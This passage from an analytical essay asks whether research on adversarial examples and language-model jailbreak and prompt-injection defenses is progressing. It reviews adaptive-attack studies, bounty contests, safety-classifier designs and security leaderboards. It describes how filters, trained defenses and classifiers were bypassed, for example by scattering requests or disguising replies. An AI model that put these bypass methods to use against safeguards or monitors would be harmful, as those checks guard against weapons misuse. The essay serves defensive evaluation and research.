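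These defenses passed their tests because they stopped one method of finding adversarial examples from working. Their designers had claimed that attacks within the limit would fail because few adversarial examples were left to find, but there were still plenty. The library's first filter has the same fault, since it blocks one reader's style of question and leaves the endings as easy to get as before.

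Adversarial training was an exception. The version by Madry and colleagues generates fresh attacks throughout training. Its classifier kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not push it below what its designers had claimed. A related method in the same batch also held up to its claim, though its designers had claimed much less. This is a problem for the claim that the whole field is degenerating, because a prediction survived a determined attack by experts. But adding other defenses to adversarial training did not help. Thermometer encoding lowered the classifier's accuracy to 30%, and PixelDefend made no difference.

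### Thirteen more defenses, 2020

Researchers responded to these studies. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defenses that their own designers tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the defenses had also become more robust, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, choosing only one example of each idea and reporting every result. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen below what had been claimed, and most were no better than having no defense. The designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

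One of the thirteen defenses deliberately obfuscated gradients by replacing a standard part of the network with one that makes the output jump at tiny changes in the input. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding the defense made the classifier weaker.

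Another of the thirteen is the latest step in a sequence that fits Lakatos's description of degeneration almost exactly. In 2017 a team proposed to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the classifier's answer changed. Others broke this defense in 2018. In 2019 a new team kept a noise check and added a second check, which rejects an image if the classifier's answer is too hard to change. The second check would have stopped the 2018 attack, but it didn't stop the next one, by Tramèr and colleagues. They started with an adversarial image that the classifier labeled with very high confidence and moved it gradually back toward the original to find an image that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 this attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

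They summed up the problem in a mock theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. Stopping a known attack is therefore very weak evidence that a defense is robust. Worrall's rule about facts that a theorist has already used applies here too, except that the designer may not have trained on the attack at all. Knowing which attacks reviewers will expect to see may be enough.

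In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay about this work published the same day, Carlini (2020) writes that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably" yes. Instead, he found that "defenses are failing in just the same way as before" and that there was no "new deep lesson" in how they broke. Most worrying to him, the designers knew about obfuscated gradients and argued at length that their results did not depend on them. According to Carlini, they were wrong in every case.

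This is the strongest evidence for degeneration in the image-classifier record, but the defenses did not all fail in the same way. In Carlini's own paper with Tramèr, no single attack worked on all thirteen. One detector failed because its designers had tested it only against attacks that produce unusually high or low classifier confidence, and Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images that produce ordinary confidence. In another defense they found no sign of obfuscated gradients. The designers' attack had aimed at slightly the wrong target, and a better one reduced accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version of the defense and from 30% to 11% in the other, so the defense kept some of its strength.

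In nearly every case the designers had attacked their own work too weakly, but the technical reasons the defenses failed were more varied. The weak attacks are a fault in how people test defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues likewise call the problem methodological. They also say that some of the thirteen ideas might still have merit. Bad testing can hide a good idea as well as a bad one, but since all thirteen defenses failed, it would be optimistic to expect many of the ideas to be good.

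Carlini himself does not answer the question in his title, and he admits near the end that he does not know the answer. He reports that the designers seriously tried to break their own defense in all but three of the thirteen papers, which he calls a big improvement. He also says he believes in this line of research.

### Twelve defenses for language models, 2025

Five years later, Carlini and Tramèr joined researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere to run the same kind of study on language models. Nasr and colleagues released it in October 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. They chose twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

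The four kinds of attack all used the same basic loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, and uses the most promising inputs to write the next batch.

- Gradient attacks adapt the method for images to text. They work poorly, because text has no small steps, and the team used this method on only one defense.
- In reinforcement learning attacks, a second language model proposes inputs, sees how the target responds and is trained to do better.
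- Search attacks keep a pool of inputs, and a language model repeatedly rewrites the best of them, for up to 800 queries per task.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The results were similar across very different types of defense. *Prompting* defenses add text that reminds the model what its user wants. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, failed almost every time against the search. A third, RPO, uses an automatically optimized prompt to protect against jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning beat it on 98% of requests.

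Three defenses, MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on stored attacks, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training that continually generates new attacks gave lasting protection.

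*Filters* are safety classifiers that look for planted instructions. The search got past three of the four at least 90% of the time when they were protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. This matches Carlini and Wagner's 2017 finding that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a hidden key while reading the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the text distracts the model. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant still tries to take the same actions. The attackers got past Data Sentinel in every case. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, their search succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know how the defense worked and 95% when they did.

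Nasr and colleagues also ran the search against models with no defense, so we can see what each defense added. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from the same year. "Stored" means a standard attack from the benchmark.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
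| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a defense tested against it on that model would have received a perfect score whether or not it had any effect.

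The defenses did better against the search attack on GPT-5 Mini than the paper's summary, which describes them as broken, suggests. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. The search covered 80 tasks, so drops of that size are probably more than chance, although Nasr and colleagues warn that results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they report no such test. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

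### What the contest adds

The human attackers did better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The participants didn't know the models' names and weren't told that a defense might be in place.

A 100% success rate here means that one person out of a few hundred found a way in. Most individual entries failed. The share that succeeded ranged from 44% in the easiest case to roughly zero, and was generally around 1% or less for GPT-5 Mini. Comparing one search run with a crowd is also a little unfair, because the run is a single attacker. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

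The contest gives only limited evidence about how much each defense helped. On one version of Gemini, 29% of entries worked without Spotlighting and 44% worked with it. Contestants could have practiced on the unprotected version first, so the higher rate does not show that Spotlighting does harm. MELON seems to have helped considerably in one case, where the success rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. At least one attack still succeeded, however, so MELON failed by the standard of a defender who needs to stop every attack.

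Whether a broken defense is also a failure in Lakatos's sense depends on what its designers predicted. A few successful attacks don't refute a paper that claims only to make attacks rarer. But a paper that reports an attack success rate near zero and calls the defense robust makes a much stronger prediction, and Nasr and colleagues refuted predictions of this kind.

### How far the 2025 result reaches

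Nasr and colleagues write that the testing of language-model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than the testing of image classifiers was a decade earlier, because designers now reuse fixed lists of old jailbreaks or run a standard attack program without adapting it to the defense. The complaint is fair, but the comparison seems exaggerated, since by Tramèr and colleagues' count hardly any designers tried an adaptive attack in 2017. A comparison with 2020 works better, because by then nearly all designers of image defenses were at least trying to break their own work. That habit did not carry over when researchers moved on to language models.

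A bigger limitation for judging jailbreak defenses is that only two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks, while the other ten were tested against prompt injections. The two problems have a lot in common, and it would be surprising if filters that fail against one worked perfectly against the other. Still, two broken jailbreak defenses are a small sample. In both cases the attacker could also see the probability the model assigned to a harmful reply, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't.

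The study also left out "plan-then-execute" systems, such as CaMeL (2025). In these systems, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any outside text, so instructions hidden in the text cannot add new actions. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios, and add that such systems suit only some tasks and make an assistant less useful. That is a sensible reason to leave them out of a test of attacks, but the headline figures therefore omit a success for the programme that limits what a fooled model can do. The evidence for degeneration comes from attempts to make the model, or a filter next to it, recognize bad input.

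It is also unclear how much anyone can infer from a batch of broken defenses. If a fifth of all published defenses were sound, twelve picked at random would still all be broken about 7% of the time, since 0.8¹² is about 0.07. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve for variety, not at random. Variety is a good way to show that a problem is widespread, but it provides little evidence about the best defense of each type. The sample included at least one commercial product, Google's Model Armor, but not the layered classifiers that Anthropic and other large developers build around their own chatbots.

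More recent work also supports the criticism of static tests. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds and changes its approach after each reply. Counting only the attacker's first turn, the success rate is between 0% and 1%, so a designer who stopped testing there would think the problem almost solved. However, the benchmark covers undefended and defended models under only one type of attacker, and it cannot settle whether defenses are improving over the years.

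Nasr and colleagues therefore want designers to spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand, and to release them in a form that others can easily attack. They warn against treating their automated attacks as the new standard to beat, since a defense that survives them may still be weak.

### Eykholt and colleagues blame the rules

Researchers with little sympathy for the attackers also think defense work is stuck. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues at IBM and Stony Brook University write in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the development of defenses "has stalled" and that after ten years the best advice is still to train the model more. At two major security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on attacks using adversarial examples and 4 on defenses against them.

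They put much of the blame on the threat model that Athalye and colleagues helped make standard. Under it, the attacker may know everything about the defense and query the model without limit, while the defender may do nothing except improve the model. In a real company, somebody would notice the attack. Their main example is a published attack on a system that looks for hospital staff snooping in patient records. Even the partial-knowledge version of the attack assumes that a nurse or doctor has seen 30% of a week's access log, or nearly 25,000 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests.

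Eykholt and colleagues then tried a defense that the usual rules exclude. An attacker searching for an adversarial example has to send the classifier many nearly identical images, so they added a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50. A gradient attack on an adversarially trained classifier succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor, but when the monitor was running, the attack succeeded before being detected in 7. The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 117,000 photographs of landmarks.

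The change of rules came with a new prediction, that attackers would give themselves away while they were searching, and the first test confirmed it. That counts against calling the change an empty repair, though it looks like one because it followed a defeat. The defense did worse in the second test. An attacker who put 35 rounds of ordinary queries between his attacks succeeded in 25 of 100 trials, and with longer gaps he nearly always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues answer that this at least takes the attacker time and money. They also concede that he could use ordinary queries to train a copy of the model and attack the copy in private.

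Their complaint is less convincing for jailbreaks. An attacker can try to jailbreak a chatbot without inside knowledge of it, and most of the people in Nasr and colleagues' contest were doing roughly what a malicious user would do. The point about monitoring does apply, since a company can suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. Studies that allow unlimited attempts don't account for this, so they probably make some deployed defenses look weaker than they are.

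### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most general version of the case in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a revised and retitled version of their 2025 paper. They start with image classifiers, where researchers had a much better-defined problem and still had not solved it after a decade. They argue that language models pose a harder problem in nearly every respect, so there is little reason to expect the next decade to go better.

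Jailbreak researchers have no exact definition of a harmful reply or of an attack. If a user types dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text, but nobody learns anything. For open models, researchers now also allow attackers to retrain the model or remove parts of it. This would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it.

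The problem is also harder to solve because defenders can no longer rely on their best tool, adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version worked on images because a computer could quickly find close to the worst possible change to each picture, and the classifier could learn from it. With text, an automated search often does worse than an inventive person. Developers can train only on attacks that somebody has thought of, and they can't tell how close those are to the worst ones.

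For related reasons, evaluations can overstate how well a defense works. If the judge that scores replies is similar to the filter that blocks them, both will tend to miss the same harmful replies, and the defense can get a nearly perfect score without blocking them.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model only has to avoid certain replies, whereas a classifier has to label every picture correctly. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to say which replies the model should avoid. Another objection to their view is that newer models are harder to jailbreak than older ones. They accept that this is generally true, but they distinguish between the average attack and the worst one. Developers may have made ordinary attacks fail more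 often, while a skilled and patient attacker can still get most models to produce harmful text.

The distinction is important, but it does not support the subtitle. If fewer people can jailbreak a model, and those who can need more time, that is meaningful progress for a company with millions of users. It is much less reassuring when a single success could help someone build a weapon. Rando and colleagues also say that poor evaluation may be keeping researchers from seeing whether they are making progress, but that is as much a reason to doubt claims of no progress as to doubt reports of success. Their arguments better support the title of the 2025 version, which said only that the problems were getting harder to solve and to evaluate.

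## The case that the field is progressing

The main evidence for progress is the layered safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own chatbots, which were not among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. People who make this case can accept that most published defenses fail. They argue that the best commercial systems are far harder to break than anything available two years earlier, that known methods account for the gain, and that other developers can copy those methods.

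### From written rules to a working classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues, describes safety classifiers trained on examples generated from a set of written rules. The approach belongs to the screening programme. The developers build the system in five steps.

1. They write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
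2. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests that cover the categories on the list, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model that has read descriptions of known techniques also invents new attacks.
4. Two language models train on the results, together with a stock of harmless requests. One learns to judge what users send, and the other learns to judge what the chatbot replies.
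5. In use, the input classifier checks each request, and the output classifier scores the reply while the chatbot is still writing it. If the score crosses a threshold, the reply stops there.

The output classifier has to judge a reply before it has seen the end. After each token *t* it gives an estimate *s*ₜ of the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful. Early in training, the developers compare each *s*ₜ with the correct verdict on the whole reply. They then shift gradually to the highest estimate so far, using

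*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*)*s*ₜ + *ω* · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

where *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The highest estimate is the one that counts in use, because a single score above the threshold ends the reply and a later low score cannot restart it. Training on it from the beginning can be unstable, since only one token in each reply then teaches the classifier anything.

When a new danger or disguise appears, the developers can edit the rules, generate fresh examples and retrain the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifiers generally improved with a larger underlying model, more training data and more kinds of disguise in that data. The developers therefore have a plan for what to try next, as Lakatos asked of a research programme.

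### What the attackers managed in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bounty program that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

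None of the 113 reports that participants submitted met that standard on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report met this bar on more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six with all attempts combined. Many of the better reports came from participants who exploited the scoring, either by softening a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out replies so long that some of the right terms were bound to appear.

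Sharma and colleagues describe this as more than 3,000 hours of attacks. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 for each of the 183 people. The result therefore shows how well the prototype withstood many people working for a few days each, but it is much weaker evidence of how the prototype would withstand a skilled team working for months.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. A filter that strict should stop most attacks, so the bounty result would mean little if the developers had not then built a usable version. For that version, they wrote rules about chemical weapons and tested it on machine-generated attacks, including 5,681 whose disguises did not appear in the classifiers' training data. The classifiers cut the success rate of these 5,681 attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points,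 or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is small enough to be due to chance. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

This was a static test. It was also not completely independent of the design, because Sharma and colleagues had used the same collection of jailbreak attempts to choose the thresholds at which the classifiers block. But choosing a couple of thresholds can inflate a result far less than training on the attacks would, and a drop from 86% to 4.4% is much too large for threshold choice to explain.

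Sharma and colleagues also sent a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty program to several versions of the system, and comparing the results shows where the gain came from.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Training to refuse | about 14% |
| Training to refuse, plus input classifier | 2% |
| Training to refuse, plus both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate for the model with no safety training is probably low because participants had watered down so many of their questions. Even so, training the model to refuse barely changed the rate on these prompts, while adding the classifiers changed it a lot. If robust training and classifier screening are separate programmes, this is evidence only for classifier screening.

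In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Sharma and colleagues reported that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic accepted one participant's technique as universal and called another's borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

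The defense failed by the strictest standard, because one universal jailbreak is enough for anyone who can obtain it. The contest gave attackers only a week, less time than a real attacker would have, but it favored them in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find this out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, although in a live product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as it found them.

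### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's staff kept attacking the system and found two general weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not read the request. Both attacks worked because one classifier read mainly requests and the other read only replies.

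In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues published a fix, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as lead authors. They replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request that prompted it. As they expected, this made both weaknesses harder to exploit, but it took 50% more compute to run. Most of the remaining work went into reducing that compute.

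The largest reduction in computation came from a linear probe. At every token, a language model computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, before choosing the next word. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

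In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination works better than either alone because their mistakes on stored attacks were less similar than those of two separate classifiers.

Anthropic tested each version in another bounty program, this time with eight questions. The table counts "high-risk" techniques, those that got adequate answers to more than five of the eight. The compute figures are relative to the older pair of classifiers.

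| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

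The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk finds on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the old rate and harder to explain by chance. But Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

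Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the table shows the older design refusing only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the final one.

A footnote about the previous version, which ran two classifiers in sequence, matters more than any of these figures. No participant in the bounty program found a technique that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Since experts broke the previous version and bounty participants did not, this result is weak evidence about whether experts could break the final one.

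Sharma and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets through may receive worse answers. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% when it worked under two of the disguises. Timm and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this drop in accuracy as an extra defense, citing newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

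### Ten minutes and seven hours

Anthropic chose the attackers, the questions and the scoring in its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks models in cooperation with the companies that make them, and by late 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading systems. Xander Davies, who works on its attacks, summarized the results in a talk that December.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team broke one model in about ten minutes with a technique that was already public, but took more than seven hours to break another model released six months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that both tests concerned biological misuse and that the later model required a new universal jailbreak. It also says the team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

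The fortyfold increase in six months comes from only two models. The ten minutes were spent finding and applying somebody else's attack, while the seven hours included inventing one. If the developer of the earlier model had blocked that one public technique, the gap might have been much smaller. The institute does not name the models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than change over time. Davies says elsewhere in the talk that some companies' current models take about 30 minutes and others' about five hours.

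The figure may understate the improvement, because the team had six more months of practice by the time it attacked the later model. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" but says that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear of a seven-hour result.

He credits deliberate work by the companies. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. If ability had accounted for most of them, defense researchers would deserve little of the credit. The result doesn't show what explains the remaining differences, but it fits with Anthropic's finding that the classifiers provided most of the protection.

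The protection is also narrow. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated on biology, and some of their classifiers detect only biological misuse. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while users post harmful replies from its model. Models that anyone can download are even easier to jailbreak, because an attacker can switch off a separate classifier and remove the refusal training with little effort.

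Davies ended by warning that attackers had improved each time defenders did, and that "we're a long way from cracking it". The red-team posts that the UK AI Security Institute published between April and November 2026 mostly cover other subjects, such as how models behave as agents and how well companies monitor them. The best source for a more recent estimate of the time needed is an interview with Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026). According to the program's notes, a determined expert would need weeks to jailbreak the best-defended models, those from Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a rough judgment, not a measurement, but it would be a large increase on seven hours.

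### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI attacked the leading models of four companies under the same conditions. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 attacks from their collection of known techniques. A program made 1,000 of the attacks by combining techniques at random, and an experienced attacker made the other 500 from combinations they expected to work.

Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI eliminated the weak attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on 8 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. If an attack worked on at least half the requests in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests there. If it worked on half of those, it went on to the full set of 72, where FAR.AI applied its 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

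| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, but none were universal against the two strongest models. No universal jailbreaks were found for the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

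The 75% threshold is stricter than it sounds because the automated judges undercounted successes. Timm and colleagues compared 600 of the judges' verdicts with human ones and found that the judges missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If those error rates were the same for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would have a measured rate of about 69% and fall below the threshold. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Techniques that worked fairly often on Claude or GPT could also have been missed, though errors of this size seem unlikely to have hidden hundreds of them.

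Timm and colleagues calculated the averages for Grok and Gemini by dividing what they spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one, and many of those found are close variants of each other, so they also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. In the domains where such an attacker could succeed, the estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Different assumptions changed the amounts but never the order of the models by cost.

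This division is impossible when a search finds no universal jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the cost. If a search of this size found three universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%. Since they found none, they can be 95% confident that the true average is below three. They calculate the cost using an average of three, which gives about $14,200. If the true average is lower, the cost is higher.

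The search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two models have the same lower bound there. Expert-guided attacks had found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3. Grok's developer evidently fixed this weakness, but the model's defenses in the other four domains stayed about as weak or became weaker.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if readily available attacks of these kinds cannot reliably get dangerous help from it. Timm and colleagues built the standard around defenses that at least some developers have publicly described and already use, such as classifiers on inputs and outputs, probes, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. If a model fails, its developer has therefore left out something known to work. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*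 (2026), FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defenses exist.

Anthropic began using its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own layered defenses with ChatGPT Agent that July. The two companies took similar general approaches and, after more than a year of adjustments, both got through the same test. This is the best support for the claim that others can copy the methods, since success evidently doesn't depend on the staff of one laboratory. It is less clear that a small company could afford the same year of work, and some large companies have not adopted defenses they could afford.

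### Attacks that adjust to the target

FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to its target model, and it calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks cost much more to run, but acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The expert's 500 combinations were also not tuned to any particular model or domain. A pass therefore shows that a developer has covered the known kinds of attack and many combinations of them.

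In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack beat leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI for a few hundred dollars each. But the attack had taken months to develop, and both companies have since added countermeasures.

Those systems were earlier than the ones on the leaderboard, but the finding is still a good reason not to treat $14,000 as the price of breaking Claude Fable 5. That figure applies to someone who searches at random among FAR.AI's combinations, and someone trying to break the model would probably use another method.

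It also exposes a weakness in judging a defense by how many hours experts need to break it for the first time. Those hours measure how hard it is to invent an attack. Once somebody has automated the invention, repeating it may take very little effort, and the defense then protects only against people who don't have the program. That protection is still very valuable to a developer worried about amateurs, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly with amateurs in mind.

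This weakens the case for progress but does not refute it. The classifiers did not resist every attack within the threat model, so anyone who called them robust in that sense in 2025 would have been wrong. But they had withstood attacks by hundreds of people for days, and specialists needed months of research to defeat them automatically. Most of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 did not take that much effort.

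### Why Gleave changed his mind

Gleave had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and argued for much of that time that attackers would keep the advantage. But in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says the problem now looks "defense dominant with the right technologies", at least when the goal is to stop models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns.

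Gleave argues that a jailbreak has to accomplish more than an adversarial example does. An attack on an image classifier needs only one wrong label, which an imperceptible change to the image can produce. A jailbreak has to get a chatbot to understand a harmful request and then write thousands of words of coherent, useful help without alerting any of several monitors. Gleave finds it especially hard for an attacker to stop the model from mentioning the harmful purpose in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching the jailbreak. He would choose that monitor if he could keep only one layer of defense.

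This is a direct reply to Rando and colleagues, who argue that language models pose a problem that is harder to define and evaluate. They may well be right, but the attacker's task is also longer, and each additional step gives a defender another chance to detect the attack. The argument is strongest for large projects that need many answers. It is weak when a single short reply would do the damage, or when an attacker splits a project into questions that look harmless individually.

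Gleave is pessimistic about knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses, especially in computing, where writing malicious software can closely resemble writing ordinary software. Developers can restrict biology questions more broadly, because fewer paying customers need to ask them. Those restrictions can still inconvenience users. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may not reflect what Fable 5 users experience.

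He also excludes models that anyone can download. FAR.AI tests every leading model of this kind and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He worries that probes may weaken a layered defense, because a probe depends on the same activations as the model it monitors, and one attack might defeat both. Sharma and colleagues' result about dissimilar mistakes doesn't settle this, because they compared the probe with a separate classifier, not with the model's own tendency to refuse.

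Gleave leads the organization that produced the leaderboard, so his opinion and the leaderboard results are not independent evidence. His change of mind still carries some weight, because he had publicly argued the opposite for years and his organization is known for breaking defenses.

### The trackers of late 2026

More recent models have gone through other public tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. Its tests use attacks from contests the company runs, in which people attack models for prizes. These are its results for three models that it added in November.

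| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but they are per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made fifty of them against GPT-6.2 Astra would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one harmful answer about chemical weapons. One answer is far from a universal jailbreak, so this is consistent with FAR.AI finding none in OpenAI's previous generation of models. The figures for Gemini 4 Neon do not show whether Google has improved since July, because Gray Swan uses different attacks and a different measure.

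Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27, 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8% of them. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, nearly forty times as high. The contest cannot show a trend over time, because both the models and the attackers change from one contest to the next. It is better evidence of differences between models, because the attackers drew on the same techniques and faced the same deadline.

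## The case that Lakatos's criteria do not fit security work

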